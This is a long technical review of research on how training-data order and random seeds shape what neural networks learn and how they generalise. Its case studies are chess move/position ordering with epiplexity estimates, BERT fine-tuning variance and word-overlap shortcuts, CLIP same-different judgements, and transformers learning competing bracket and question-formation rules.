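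The chess runs differed in the order of the text within each example, whereas the modular addition runs differed in the order of the examples. A language model predicts each character from the characters before it, so moving the board position to the front changes the task. One model has to write out the position that a list of moves leads to, and the other has to predict the moves that led to a given position. The two models would differ even if every gradient step used all the games, which would make the order of the examples irrelevant. The experiment is therefore not an order-only comparison and gives no evidence about shuffling, but it can test whether the model with the lower loss on the same information also does better elsewhere. Training made a single pass over the games, so the running loss was a fair estimate of held-out loss and repeated examples can't explain the result.

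### Why an ideal predictor has the same loss in both orders

Loss can be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. The *entropy* H(X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach on X, and H(Y|X) is the lowest it can reach on Y after seeing X. With X for the moves and Y for the final position, the chain rule of information theory gives

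H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

An ideal predictor therefore has the same total loss on both versions. In chess the moves determine the final position, so H(Y|X) is zero. If the moves of a typical game take 200 bits and the position takes 60, the total is 200 + 0 = 200 bits with the moves first and 60 + 140 = 200 bits with the position first, because knowing the final position reduces the loss on the moves by 60 bits.

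Recovering those 60 bits takes computation. A model that can work out only half of what the position implies about the moves uses 170 bits to encode them, which brings its total to 230 bits.

The gap is easiest to see with a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert, such as multiplication. If two primes are drawn at random from a list of 1,024, each takes 10 bits. When the text gives the primes and then their product, the total is 20 bits, because the product can be computed from the primes. When the product comes first, an ideal predictor needs about 19 bits for the product and one more for the order of the primes. A predictor that can't factor might need 19 bits for the product and another 10 for the first prime, then get the second by division. With a list this short, a computer could try every prime, but for primes hundreds of digits long, no known method on an ordinary computer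 can factor the product fast enough.

Finzi and colleagues prove a general version for *one-way permutations*, functions that rearrange the set of n-bit strings and are quick to compute, but that no fast program can invert with more than a negligible chance of success. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Let X be a random string and Y = f(X). Each string on its own takes about n bits. If X comes first, Y adds almost nothing, because a predictor can compute f. If Y comes first, sampling a guess from any fast predictor's probabilities for X is a way to try to invert f. If that guess is right with probability q, the average loss on X is at least log(1/q). Since q shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, the extra loss eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. This guaranteed gap is small compared with n, but a predictor with unlimited computation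 would have no gap.

Chess comes with no such proof, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. They only argue that the position-first version resembles the hard direction.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

The theorem is only about loss. A higher loss might just mean that a model failed to learn something, and then there would be no reason to expect better transfer. To measure what a model did learn, Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples like it, within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

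|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its expected loss on the whole dataset. For the program that wins, the length |P| is the epiplexity of the data and the expected loss is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is thus the amount of structure worth storing in a program of limited speed, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that program.

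Random digits have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats every digit as equally likely predicts them as well as any other. A repeating pattern is low in both.

A higher loss therefore doesn't by itself mean that the data has more structure. Finzi and colleagues show this with cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Transformers had to predict the row 48 steps after a given starting row. Under rule 15, the loss fell quickly to its minimum. Under rule 30, it never fell, so the data had the highest time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, it fell slowly over a long stretch of training to an intermediate level, and the data had the most epiplexity. If the position-first version of chess were like rule 30, its higher loss would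 bring no benefit.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training curve

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks as the programs. They measure each program's length by counting the bits needed to reproduce the network's training. Counting the bits needed to store all the weights would greatly overstate the length, since a large network trained on little data contains little information.

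The simpler of their two methods is *prequential coding*. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch using the network's own probabilities, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch. Both then train on the batch, which keeps their networks identical, and move on to the next one. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network, and the total length of the messages is the area under the running loss curve.

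That total also covers the data, so the next step is to subtract what the same data would cost under the final network. With Z_i for the batch at step i, P_i for the network just before it trains on that batch and P_M for the final network, the estimate is

Σ [log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)].

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The table gives this area for two invented runs of five million characters each, with losses in bits per character.

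| Million characters | Loss, run A | Excess over A's final loss | Loss, run B | Excess over B's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Second | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Total (million bits) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Run B ends with the higher loss, 1.2 against 1.0, but its estimated epiplexity is 4.0 million bits against 2.5 million.

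The example also shows the method's weakness. A badly chosen learning rate could have produced run B's curve from run A's data, and the larger area would then reflect slow learning rather than more structure. Finzi and colleagues therefore tune the learning rate and, for each compute budget, search for the model size and amount of training data that give the smallest sum of program length and loss. A comparison between two datasets is reliable only if this tuning is done well.

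The subtraction isn't rigorous either, because both totals are upper limits on the true description lengths, and the difference between two upper limits needn't be an upper limit on anything. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) add that the subtraction gives no code from which a receiver could rebuild the model alone. In their alternative, a student network trains on text it generates itself, and a teacher network trained on real data picks which samples the student uses. The code records only the teacher's picks, which take few bits when the two networks nearly agree. Its length is roughly the sum, over all steps, of the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.

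The area estimate is usually several times larger than this one. Finzi and colleagues found that the two estimates ranked datasets similarly in their comparisons, especially datasets of the same kind, but they say this agreement isn't guaranteed.

For chess, Finzi and colleagues used the teacher and student method, with models of 1 million to 160 million parameters and 3 to 24 layers. The teachers trained on 5 billion characters. With little compute, the two versions were about equal. As compute increased, the position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. They show the sizes of these gaps only in a graph. They suggest that small models learn surface statistics common to both versions, and that only larger models learn enough beyond these to need a better representation of the board.

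Epiplexity can't rank two shuffles of one training set, because it is a property of the distribution that the data come from, and two random shuffles of independent examples come from the same distribution. Any difference in area between two shuffle seeds would come from the particular runs. Sorting the examples does change the distribution of the sequence, but the area is then meaningful only if the final model is scored on each training example, as in the formula. A flat line at the last recorded loss can't replace those scores, because the last examples may be unusually easy or hard. With repeated data, the running loss also falls as the model memorises, so using the area would count memorised examples as structure. The reshuffled run on modular addition would have scored well for this reason.

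### Transfer to puzzles and position evaluation

For the transfer tests, Finzi and colleagues fine-tuned 24-layer models with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples. One task was to find the right moves in Lichess puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2,000. The other was to judge which side stands better in a position by sorting it into one of nine classes, based on its score from the chess program Stockfish. The classes range from a disadvantage of at least eight pawns to an advantage of at least eight.

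The two models were about equally accurate on the puzzles, and the position-first model was significantly more accurate on the evaluations. The paper shows the accuracies in a chart, but its text doesn't report how many times the training was repeated, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference is due to the random seed. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2026), the blogger Suhas Kotha explains the paper and takes the result to suggest that the position-first model generalises better. That conclusion is too broad, because the model was clearly more accurate on only one of the two tasks.

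Finzi and colleagues think that predicting moves from the final position forces a model to represent the board more richly, and that this helps it evaluate positions. The best support for the claim about richer representation comes from another experiment in the paper, where models predicted sequences of eight symbols that followed a random table of transition probabilities. The text before each sequence showed the table with some columns missing. The models reached a loss that requires both reading the columns shown and inferring the missing ones from the sequence. Estimated epiplexity was higher than when the whole table was visible or missing. So having to infer hidden information can add a mechanism to a model. But the chess experiment has no comparable check of what the models learned, so the richer representation of the board is a guess based on the transfer scores.

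The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the position-first model was more familiar with the evaluation format. Each evaluation example consists of a position, a vertical bar and the class. The position-first model had already trained on billions of characters of text in which it had to predict what follows a position and a bar. The moves-first model had only seen positions at the end of a game, after the moves that led to them. This advantage should disappear on the puzzles, which consist of move sequences according to the paper's appendix. Familiarity with the format would therefore produce the observed pattern of one win and one tie, whatever the epiplexity of the data. Fine-tuning both models to evaluate a game from its moves instead of its position would separate the two explanations. If the position-first model still won, it would be much more believable that it had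 learned a richer representation.

Even without that problem, two versions of one dataset can't show that epiplexity predicts transfer. The position-first version differed in epiplexity, loss and format, and any of these differences could explain the transfer results equally well. Comparing transfer across model sizes would be a better test. If epiplexity predicts transfer, the gap in transfer should vanish at small computing budgets, as the gap in epiplexity does, and grow with the budget. Finzi and colleagues report transfer for only one model size. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task.

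### Later tests on text

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between epiplexity and transfer as previously "largely untested". The study isn't an independent check, because two of the researchers also worked on the original paper. It also varies which text a model trains on instead of the order within each example.

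They first trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text for training language models. These parts were web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, medical papers and scientific preprints. The estimated epiplexity of each part correlated with the model's average accuracy on seven benchmark tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). With only five points, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.99. Subject matter could also explain the correlation, because the benchmarks consist mostly of everyday or school-level questions in English, which resemble web pages more than code. Su and colleagues found that training on the web pages alone beat training on a mixture chosen by a leading method.

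Their second experiment is stronger because it deliberately raises epiplexity and then measures transfer. Their method, EpiSelect, keeps shifting the training mixture towards the kinds of text estimated to add the most epiplexity. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with ADO, an earlier method that favours text on which the loss is falling fastest. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks over three seeds, with the standard deviation.

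| Model size | Ordinary sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% ± 0.5 | 39.4% ± 0.2 | 39.5% ± 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% ± 0.2 | 42.8% ± 0.2 | 43.3% ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect beat ordinary sampling by about a percentage point at both sizes. Its results against ADO were mixed. At the smaller size, EpiSelect's data had higher measured epiplexity than ADO's, but the accuracies were practically the same. At the larger size, EpiSelect's accuracy was half a percentage point higher. Epiplexity is therefore a plausible guide to choosing text, though the gains so far are small. These comparisons don't settle the chess result, where the main doubt is still the format of the fine-tuning examples.

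## Pretrained networks fine-tuned with different batch orders

The networks in the modular addition experiment started from random weights. *Fine-tuning* takes a network already trained on a large general dataset and trains it further on a smaller, more specific one. Repeated runs from the same network share nearly all their starting weights, so they come close to differing only in data order. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used models that are small and old by current standards, so the size of the effects may not carry over to newer ones.

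### Judging whether two objects are the same

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to judge whether the two objects in an image were identical or different. They made four sets of images, showing squiggles (random closed outlines), handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of real objects. They trained each network on one set, then tested it on new objects of the same kind (held-out accuracy) and on objects from the other three sets (out-of-distribution accuracy).

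The most successful networks started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their captions. One was a vision transformer (ViT), which can compare distant parts of an image from its first layer. The other was ResNet-50, an older design that combines neighbouring pixels first. Fine-tuning used 6,400 images in batches of 128 for 70 epochs, or 3,500 steps, with five seeds for each network and training set. The table gives median accuracies for the ViT and the ResNet that generalised best.

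| Network | Trained on | Held-out accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Runs that did much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% characters, 99.1% shapes, 96.7% photographs | 1 of 5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Characters | 97.4% | 82.1% squiggles, 92.8% shapes, 91.8% photographs | 2 of 5 |

The worse runs were clearly less accurate on all three unfamiliar sets, which happened with no other combination of network and training set. Tartaglini and colleagues plot each run's accuracy but don't give the numbers, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. They write that batching was the only source of randomness, because the pretrained weights were fixed, and conclude that the order of the examples determines whether a network finds the general solution.

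The five runs may also have differed in the starting weights of their final layer. To adapt each network to the task, the researchers added a linear classifier with random starting weights, and their description of the method does not establish whether these weights were the same in every run. If they were not, the seed changed both the weights and the batch order. Starting every run from one saved copy of the whole network, including the classifier, would remove the doubt.

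The study's loss curves are averages over the five seeds, so they can't show whether training loss would have revealed the worse runs. Held-out accuracy probably would have done little to identify them, since the CLIP ViTs scored close to 100% on new objects of the kind they had trained on. In this study, training loss failed most clearly to predict generalisation in networks that started from random weights. When these networks trained on squiggles, their loss went to zero but their held-out accuracy stayed at chance, so they had memorised the images.

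A network can learn the comparison and still have low accuracy on unfamiliar images. These networks seem to answer "same" when their internal encodings of the two objects are similar enough, and the cutoff that works for one kind of object may be wrong for another. A CLIP ViT trained on coloured shapes had a median accuracy of only 55.4% on handwritten characters, but its AUC was 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a random "same" image gets a higher score for "same" than a random "different" image, so guessing gives 0.5. The network mostly ranked the images correctly but put the cutoff in the wrong place. The worse run on squiggles may have had this problem, and its AUC on the three unfamiliar sets would show whether it did.

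### Word-overlap shortcuts in BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a similar contrast in a larger experiment on language. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on a dataset called MNLI. Each example has two sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the classifier layer added to BERT.

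They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It works for many ordinary pairs, but "The chef thanked the waiter" doesn't imply "The waiter thanked the chef".

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
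| HANS, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The runs also agreed closely on individual MNLI examples. Any two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples. Held-out accuracy would have given almost no basis for choosing between the runs, even though one could be wrong on every swapped sentence and another right on two-thirds of them.

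Guessing would give 50% on HANS, so a run that scored near zero applied the shortcut almost every time. Even the best run got only 55% of the misleading pairs right, and every run failed on passives. The seeds changed how heavily BERT relied on the shortcut, but BERT didn't fully learn the grammar with any of them. McCoy and colleagues don't report training loss, so their results are only indirect evidence against it as a predictor of generalisation. They also can't say how much of the variation came from order.

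### Separating order from the classifier's starting weights

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used separate seeds for the data order and the starting classifier weights. They fine-tuned a larger version of BERT with 340 million weights, and only the new classifier's 2,048 weights started at random. On each of three small datasets, they combined 25 sets of classifier weights with 25 data orders, for 625 runs. On a larger fourth dataset, SST, they combined 15 of each, for 225 runs. Many runs shared starting classifier weights and differed in order, so this is the closest of the BERT experiments to an order-only comparison.

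The table gives the average standard deviation of the validation score, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and task | Only order varies | Only classifier weights vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| SST: is a film review positive? | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 |

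Changing only the order produced a spread of 6.6 percentage points in accuracy on RTE, almost as much as changing both the order and the classifier weights. Changing only the weights also produced almost the whole spread. On RTE, fixing the order removes about 6% of the variance (1 − (0.067/0.069)²), and fixing the weights removes about 9%. Most of the variation therefore came from other randomness, such as dropout, or from the particular combination of order and weights, since an order that works well with one classifier may do badly with another. The experiment can't separate these because it ran each combination only once.

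Dodge and colleagues nevertheless conclude that some orders are better than others, because the best and worst orders on each dataset differed significantly. They picked those extremes after seeing the scores, so a significant difference was likely even if all orders were equally good. With 25 equally good orders and normally distributed scores, the best and worst would typically differ with a p-value of around 0.008. The reported p-values on the three small datasets were 0.008, 0.003 and 0.011, close to what chance alone would give. On SST the p-value was 0.000013, far below the roughly 0.02 typical of chance with 15 orders. The evidence that some orders are better is therefore good only on SST, where the whole spread was about a quarter of a percentage point.

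Some of the spread on the small datasets came from failed runs, which did no better than always giving the most common answer. These runs can be identified from their training loss. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that the loss of failed runs on RTE stayed near ln 2 ≈ 0.69 throughout, the loss from giving two answers equal probability. In these runs, the gradients in the lower layers almost vanished early in training. Smaller steps at the start made fine-tuning more stable, as did training for longer at a lower learning rate.

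Among the runs that succeeded, Mosbach and colleagues found noticeably different validation accuracy at almost the same training loss. A flat loss curve is thus good evidence that a run has failed, but small differences in training loss between successful runs are little help in predicting which generalises better. Their study didn't separate the effect of data order from that of the classifier's initial weights. Dodge and colleagues released the training loss at every step of all 2,100 of their runs, but didn't analyse how well it predicts validation scores. Their data may be enough to test whether it does when only the order differs, by comparing successful runs that share initial classifier weights.

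Small test sets account for some of the remaining differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs on MRPC for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. With enough test data, most of the differences between seeds would therefore disappear for the smaller model but not for the larger one. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller model, but noise of this size is far too small to explain a range from 0% to 66%.

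### How early batches could decide which rule a network learns

The usual explanation for these results is that several rules fit the training data about equally well. In the coloured shapes used by Tartaglini and colleagues, identical objects match in colour, texture and shape, and different ones differ in all three, so a network could get the training images right by comparing any one of these. To see which features the networks used, the researchers tested pairs that matched in only some respects. When colour and texture matched but shape did not, a CLIP ViT trained on the coloured shapes classified 89% of pairs as the same, compared with 2% after training on plain grey shapes.

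Even the networks that did well after training on squiggles had learned a rule other than exact equality. Their median accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 97.7% to 51.6% when the "different" pairs were an object and its mirror image, because they classified almost every pair as the same. Training on random pairs of squiggles does little to teach a network to treat mirror images as different. These figures are medians over five seeds, so they show that training data can be consistent with more than one rule, but not that data order determines which rule a network learns.

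Two rules that give the same answers with the same confidence on every training example have the same training loss. Once a network has learned one of them, the gradient towards the other is small. In a task with two answers, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start, p is about 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the network learns a shortcut that raises p to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01 and the gradient towards any other rule falls to a fiftieth of its initial size. If the first few batches happen to favour the shortcut, the gradients from later batches may therefore be too small to replace it.

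MNLI fits this account only approximately, because it contains some exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found several among the 526 examples that every run got wrong. A model that learned the exceptions should have a slightly lower loss. But if they made up one example in 200, say, getting all of them right would add at most half a percentage point to accuracy, which would be hard to notice among runs that already range from 83.6% to 84.8%.

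The experiments establish that runs with nearly equal held-out accuracy can differ greatly on unfamiliar inputs. Some evidence is consistent with early batches causing the difference, but this is a conjecture. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to a network early in training reliably send otherwise identical runs to different solutions, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. Their work includes fine-tuning, but two solutions with different weights may still follow the same rule. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up to the BERT experiment that links weights and rules more closely. Juneja and colleagues found that runs that relied on word overlap and runs that used more grammar ended up in separate low-loss regions.

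On the three small datasets, Dodge and colleagues also found that validation scores partway through the first epoch largely predicted the final ranking of runs. However, much of that predictive power could come from runs that had already failed. A direct test of whether early batches determine which rule a network learns would give several runs the same starting weights and first hundred batches, then shuffle the rest differently for each. If early batches do determine the rule, those runs should agree on unfamiliar inputs much more often than runs that differ from the start.

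Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs may not fully identify the rule either. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), a later study of same-different judgements, points out that very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour.

### Fine-tuning newer language models

Few experiments on recent language models vary only the batch order. Papers more often report the spread over a few seeds, without separating the effect of batch order from the seed's other effects. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 in RTE accuracy over five seeds (a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points). *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measures the joint effect of batch order and starting weights on a model's cognitive biases over three seeds.

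A reported spread over seeds may not include any variation from data order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which trains models on images and text, the seed changed the starting weights and dropout but was not passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs in each group used the same sequence of batches. The paper discloses this and gives a one-line fix, but the same mistake could easily go unnoticed in other work.

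*LLM Complexity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with a curriculum gave higher accuracy than random order on most held-out problems and generalised better to algorithms absent from the training data. But this curriculum samples examples by complexity, so, like many others, it can change how often examples appear as well as their order.

*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (Iyer, 2026) describes two fine-tuning runs of a 900-million-parameter language model on almost the same data, except that one run also included 338 conversations about computer security, about 0.03% of the total. The validation losses were 0.40233 and 0.40231 bits per byte. When another language model graded each run's answers to 17 questions, the run with the extra conversations did better on security and worse on general knowledge. This trade-off was not visible in the losses, but the grades are weak evidence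 that it was real because a time limit cut off 15 of the 34 answers.

The best available figures that separate the effects of order and starting weights in a more recent language model come from pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model from scratch on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), with five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to rank the two sources. If their effects were independent and additive, the standard deviation with both varying would have been about 0.0105. As in the BERT experiments, either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together.

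## Transformers that learn different bracket rules from the same examples

In the BERT fine-tuning experiments, McCoy and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar inputs but did not separate data order from starting weights, while Dodge and colleagues separated the two but used ordinary validation data. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) separated data order from starting weights and tested on unfamiliar inputs, using 270 small transformers trained from random starting weights. A follow-up study investigated whether the rule each model learned can be identified from its internals.

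The models had to label strings of round brackets as right or wrong, and two rules fit all the training examples. Under the nested rule, every closing bracket must pair with an earlier opening bracket, and no bracket may be left unpaired. Under the equal-count rule, a string only needs as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the equal-count rule accepts ")(".

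The two rules differ in what they require of *depth*, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The equal-count rule requires only that the depth ends at 0, while the nested rule also requires that it never falls below 0. In ")(" the depth goes from −1 to 0, so the string satisfies the equal-count rule but not the nested rule.

Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The researchers had to filter the data because about 16% of random strings of 20 brackets have equal counts without nesting properly. They reserved such strings for the out-of-distribution test and labelled them "wrong". A model that applies the nested rule perfectly therefore scores 100% on this test, and one that applies the equal-count rule perfectly scores 0%. Treating the nested rule as correct is a convention, since the training data support both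 rules equally.

### Crossing shuffle seeds with weight seeds

Each model trained on the 200,000 strings five times, in a new order on every pass. The shuffle seed determined all five orders, and a separate seed determined the starting weights. The researchers combined three shuffle seeds with five weight seeds, for 15 runs in each of 18 settings. The settings covered one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

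The 15 runs of one setting form a grid, with a row for each weight seed and a column for each shuffle seed. The three runs in each row differ only in the order of the data, while the five runs in each column share the same order but have different starting weights. The scores of five runs usually spread more widely than those of three, even when the two seeds matter equally (about 37% more widely if the scores are normally distributed), so the researchers used only three randomly chosen weight seeds to make the comparison fair.

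Neither the seed for the starting weights nor the seed for the data order affected accuracy on the usual held-out, in-distribution test, which was at least 99% in every run. On the out-of-distribution test, changing just one seed often moved accuracy by 10 percentage points or more, and the largest difference exceeded 90 points. These differences had a similar distribution for both seeds, so data order affected out-of-distribution accuracy about as much as starting weights did.

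These figures combine results from settings where the outcome varied and settings where it hardly did. The table shows how many models were at each extreme of out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Layers | Models | Exactly 0% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

All the one-layer models with weight decay learned the equal-count rule, and all the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay leaned towards the nested rule. In those settings, the order of the data did not change which rule the models favoured. Three-layer models varied most. An average over all settings therefore understates how much order matters where models can learn either rule. The number of attention heads had no significant effect.

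Scores in the middle are harder to interpret, because a model that follows a consistent rule can score about the same as one that guesses. Twelve one-layer models without weight decay scored about 55% and gave almost identical answers, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. This rule correctly rejects the roughly 55% of test strings that begin with a closing bracket. On ordinary data it would be right only about 75% of the time, because half of the invalid strings also begin with an opening bracket. The models reached 99% on that data, so they must also have had some other method, which had little influence on the unfamiliar strings.

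The comparison within rows shows that order can change the result for given starting weights. The similar spreads don't show whether some orders favour the nested rule whatever the starting weights. One could test this by checking whether the same shuffle seed ranks highest in most rows of a grid. Li and colleagues released the weights of all 270 models, so this should need no new training.

Part of the spread may also depend on when training stopped. Models could settle into the equal-count rule at about the time they became accurate on ordinary strings, but usually took much longer to settle into the nested rule. By a fairly strict criterion, only 53% of the transformers had settled near either rule by the end of training. If two runs' scores are still changing when training stops, the gap between them may not last.

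### Predicting the rule from attention

In a transformer, an *attention head* gives each position in the text a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. The follow-up study looked at the weights at the marker that ends each string. It used ordinary validation strings in which the depth was negative at some brackets and not at others, such as "()))(", where the depths are 1, 0, −1, −2 and −1.

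The researchers called a head hierarchical if it sorted brackets by the sign of their depth on at least 80% of these strings. They found two kinds. A *violation-detecting* head favours brackets with negative depth, which break the nested rule. A *sign-matching* head favours brackets whose depth has the same sign as the final depth, counting zero as positive. In "()))(", both kinds favour the last three brackets. In "())(", where the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, the violation-detecting head favours the third bracket and the sign-matching head favours the other three.

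A model that showed either kind of head on ordinary strings had probably learned the nested rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the out-of-distribution test. The published rates imply that about 70% of all 180 scored that high, so knowing whether a model has such a head helps predict its result.

But 32% of the models that scored above 50% had no such head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) offers an explanation: a transformer can handle balanced brackets well with nearly uniform attention, which gives every bracket about the same weight. For example, a first layer could average the brackets up to each position, counting an opening bracket as 1 and a closing bracket as −1. This average is negative exactly where the depth is negative. A second layer could then average over the whole string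 to detect any negative positions. Neither layer would need a head that singles out particular brackets. This construction needs two layers, which may be why no one-layer model learned the nested rule.

The researchers also fitted their predictors on 150 of the 270 models, chosen at random, and tested them on the other 120. In a harder test, they held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay. As predictors, they tried the presence of a hierarchical head and five summary statistics of attention, such as the largest weight and the average position of attention. They compared these with a predictor that used only the model's settings. The table gives the AUC for identifying models that follow the nested rule, where guessing gives 0.5.

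| Information used | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first test, the settings alone did best. Much of that success comes from easy cases, such as one-layer models, which never learn the nested rule. The second test is more relevant to data order because its 30 models differ only in their seeds and number of heads. The settings were almost useless for telling these models apart, while attention still helped, with an AUC of 0.73. That is far from perfect, and it reflects differences in starting weights as well as data order. Testing only runs with the same weight seed would show how well attention identifies the effect of order alone.

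The predictions use no out-of-distribution inputs, but they depend on knowledge that is often unavailable. The researchers knew both candidate rules, so they could choose a pattern suited to one of them. The predictor based on attention statistics also had to be trained on models whose rule was already known. Someone comparing two language models without knowing how they might differ would lack both kinds of knowledge.

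### Attention that predicts a rule without implementing it

A head may appear in models that follow the nested rule without causing them to follow it. To check, the researchers replaced every head's attention with uniform attention and repeated the out-of-distribution test. If a head implements the nested rule, removing its attention pattern should lower the score.

The score did fall for models whose heads were violation-detecting on the test strings, but it rose for models with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching pattern predicted the nested rule just as well, yet it pushed the models' answers towards the equal-count rule. The result was the same when the researchers removed the pattern from one head at a time, and when they used each head's average pattern instead of uniform attention.

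This may be because each test string ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head favours the brackets that obey the nested rule and takes less information from those that break it. The researchers think these heads may be a by-product of learning the nested rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network, made the heads more common.

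Of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings, 25% consistently favoured violations on the out-of-distribution strings. So the ordinary strings are enough to predict which rule a model will probably follow, but they don't establish what a particular head will do when the rules disagree.

In-distribution accuracy also would not have shown what the heads were doing. Making all attention uniform lowered it by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on the in-distribution and generalisation tests correlated at only 0.24. Perhaps the models had several ways to classify ordinary strings and fewer that worked on the strings in the generalisation test. A researcher who removed a head and saw no change in accuracy on held-out, in-distribution strings could wrongly conclude that the head had no effect on generalisation.

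### Sentence structure or word order

A similar ambiguity arises when language models learn to turn statements into questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on simple artificial English in which two rules fit the training questions. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The training questions came only from sentences where these were the same verb. The rules differ on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule turns into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

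In Qin and colleagues' experiment, training loss followed nearly the same course across 50 seeds, and in-distribution accuracy was equally consistent. But accuracy on sentences where the rules give different answers varied greatly between seeds, and fluctuated within single runs after the loss had levelled off. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so the experiment can't show how much of this variation came from order. The bracket results make it plausible that order contributed substantially.

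On the original training data, every run was following the linear rule when its training loss levelled off, and any move towards the hierarchical rule came later. A test of behaviour early in training would therefore not have distinguished runs that later learned different rules. This timing complicates the idea that early batches decide which rule a model learns, although the runs' weights may already have differed in ways that settled the outcome.

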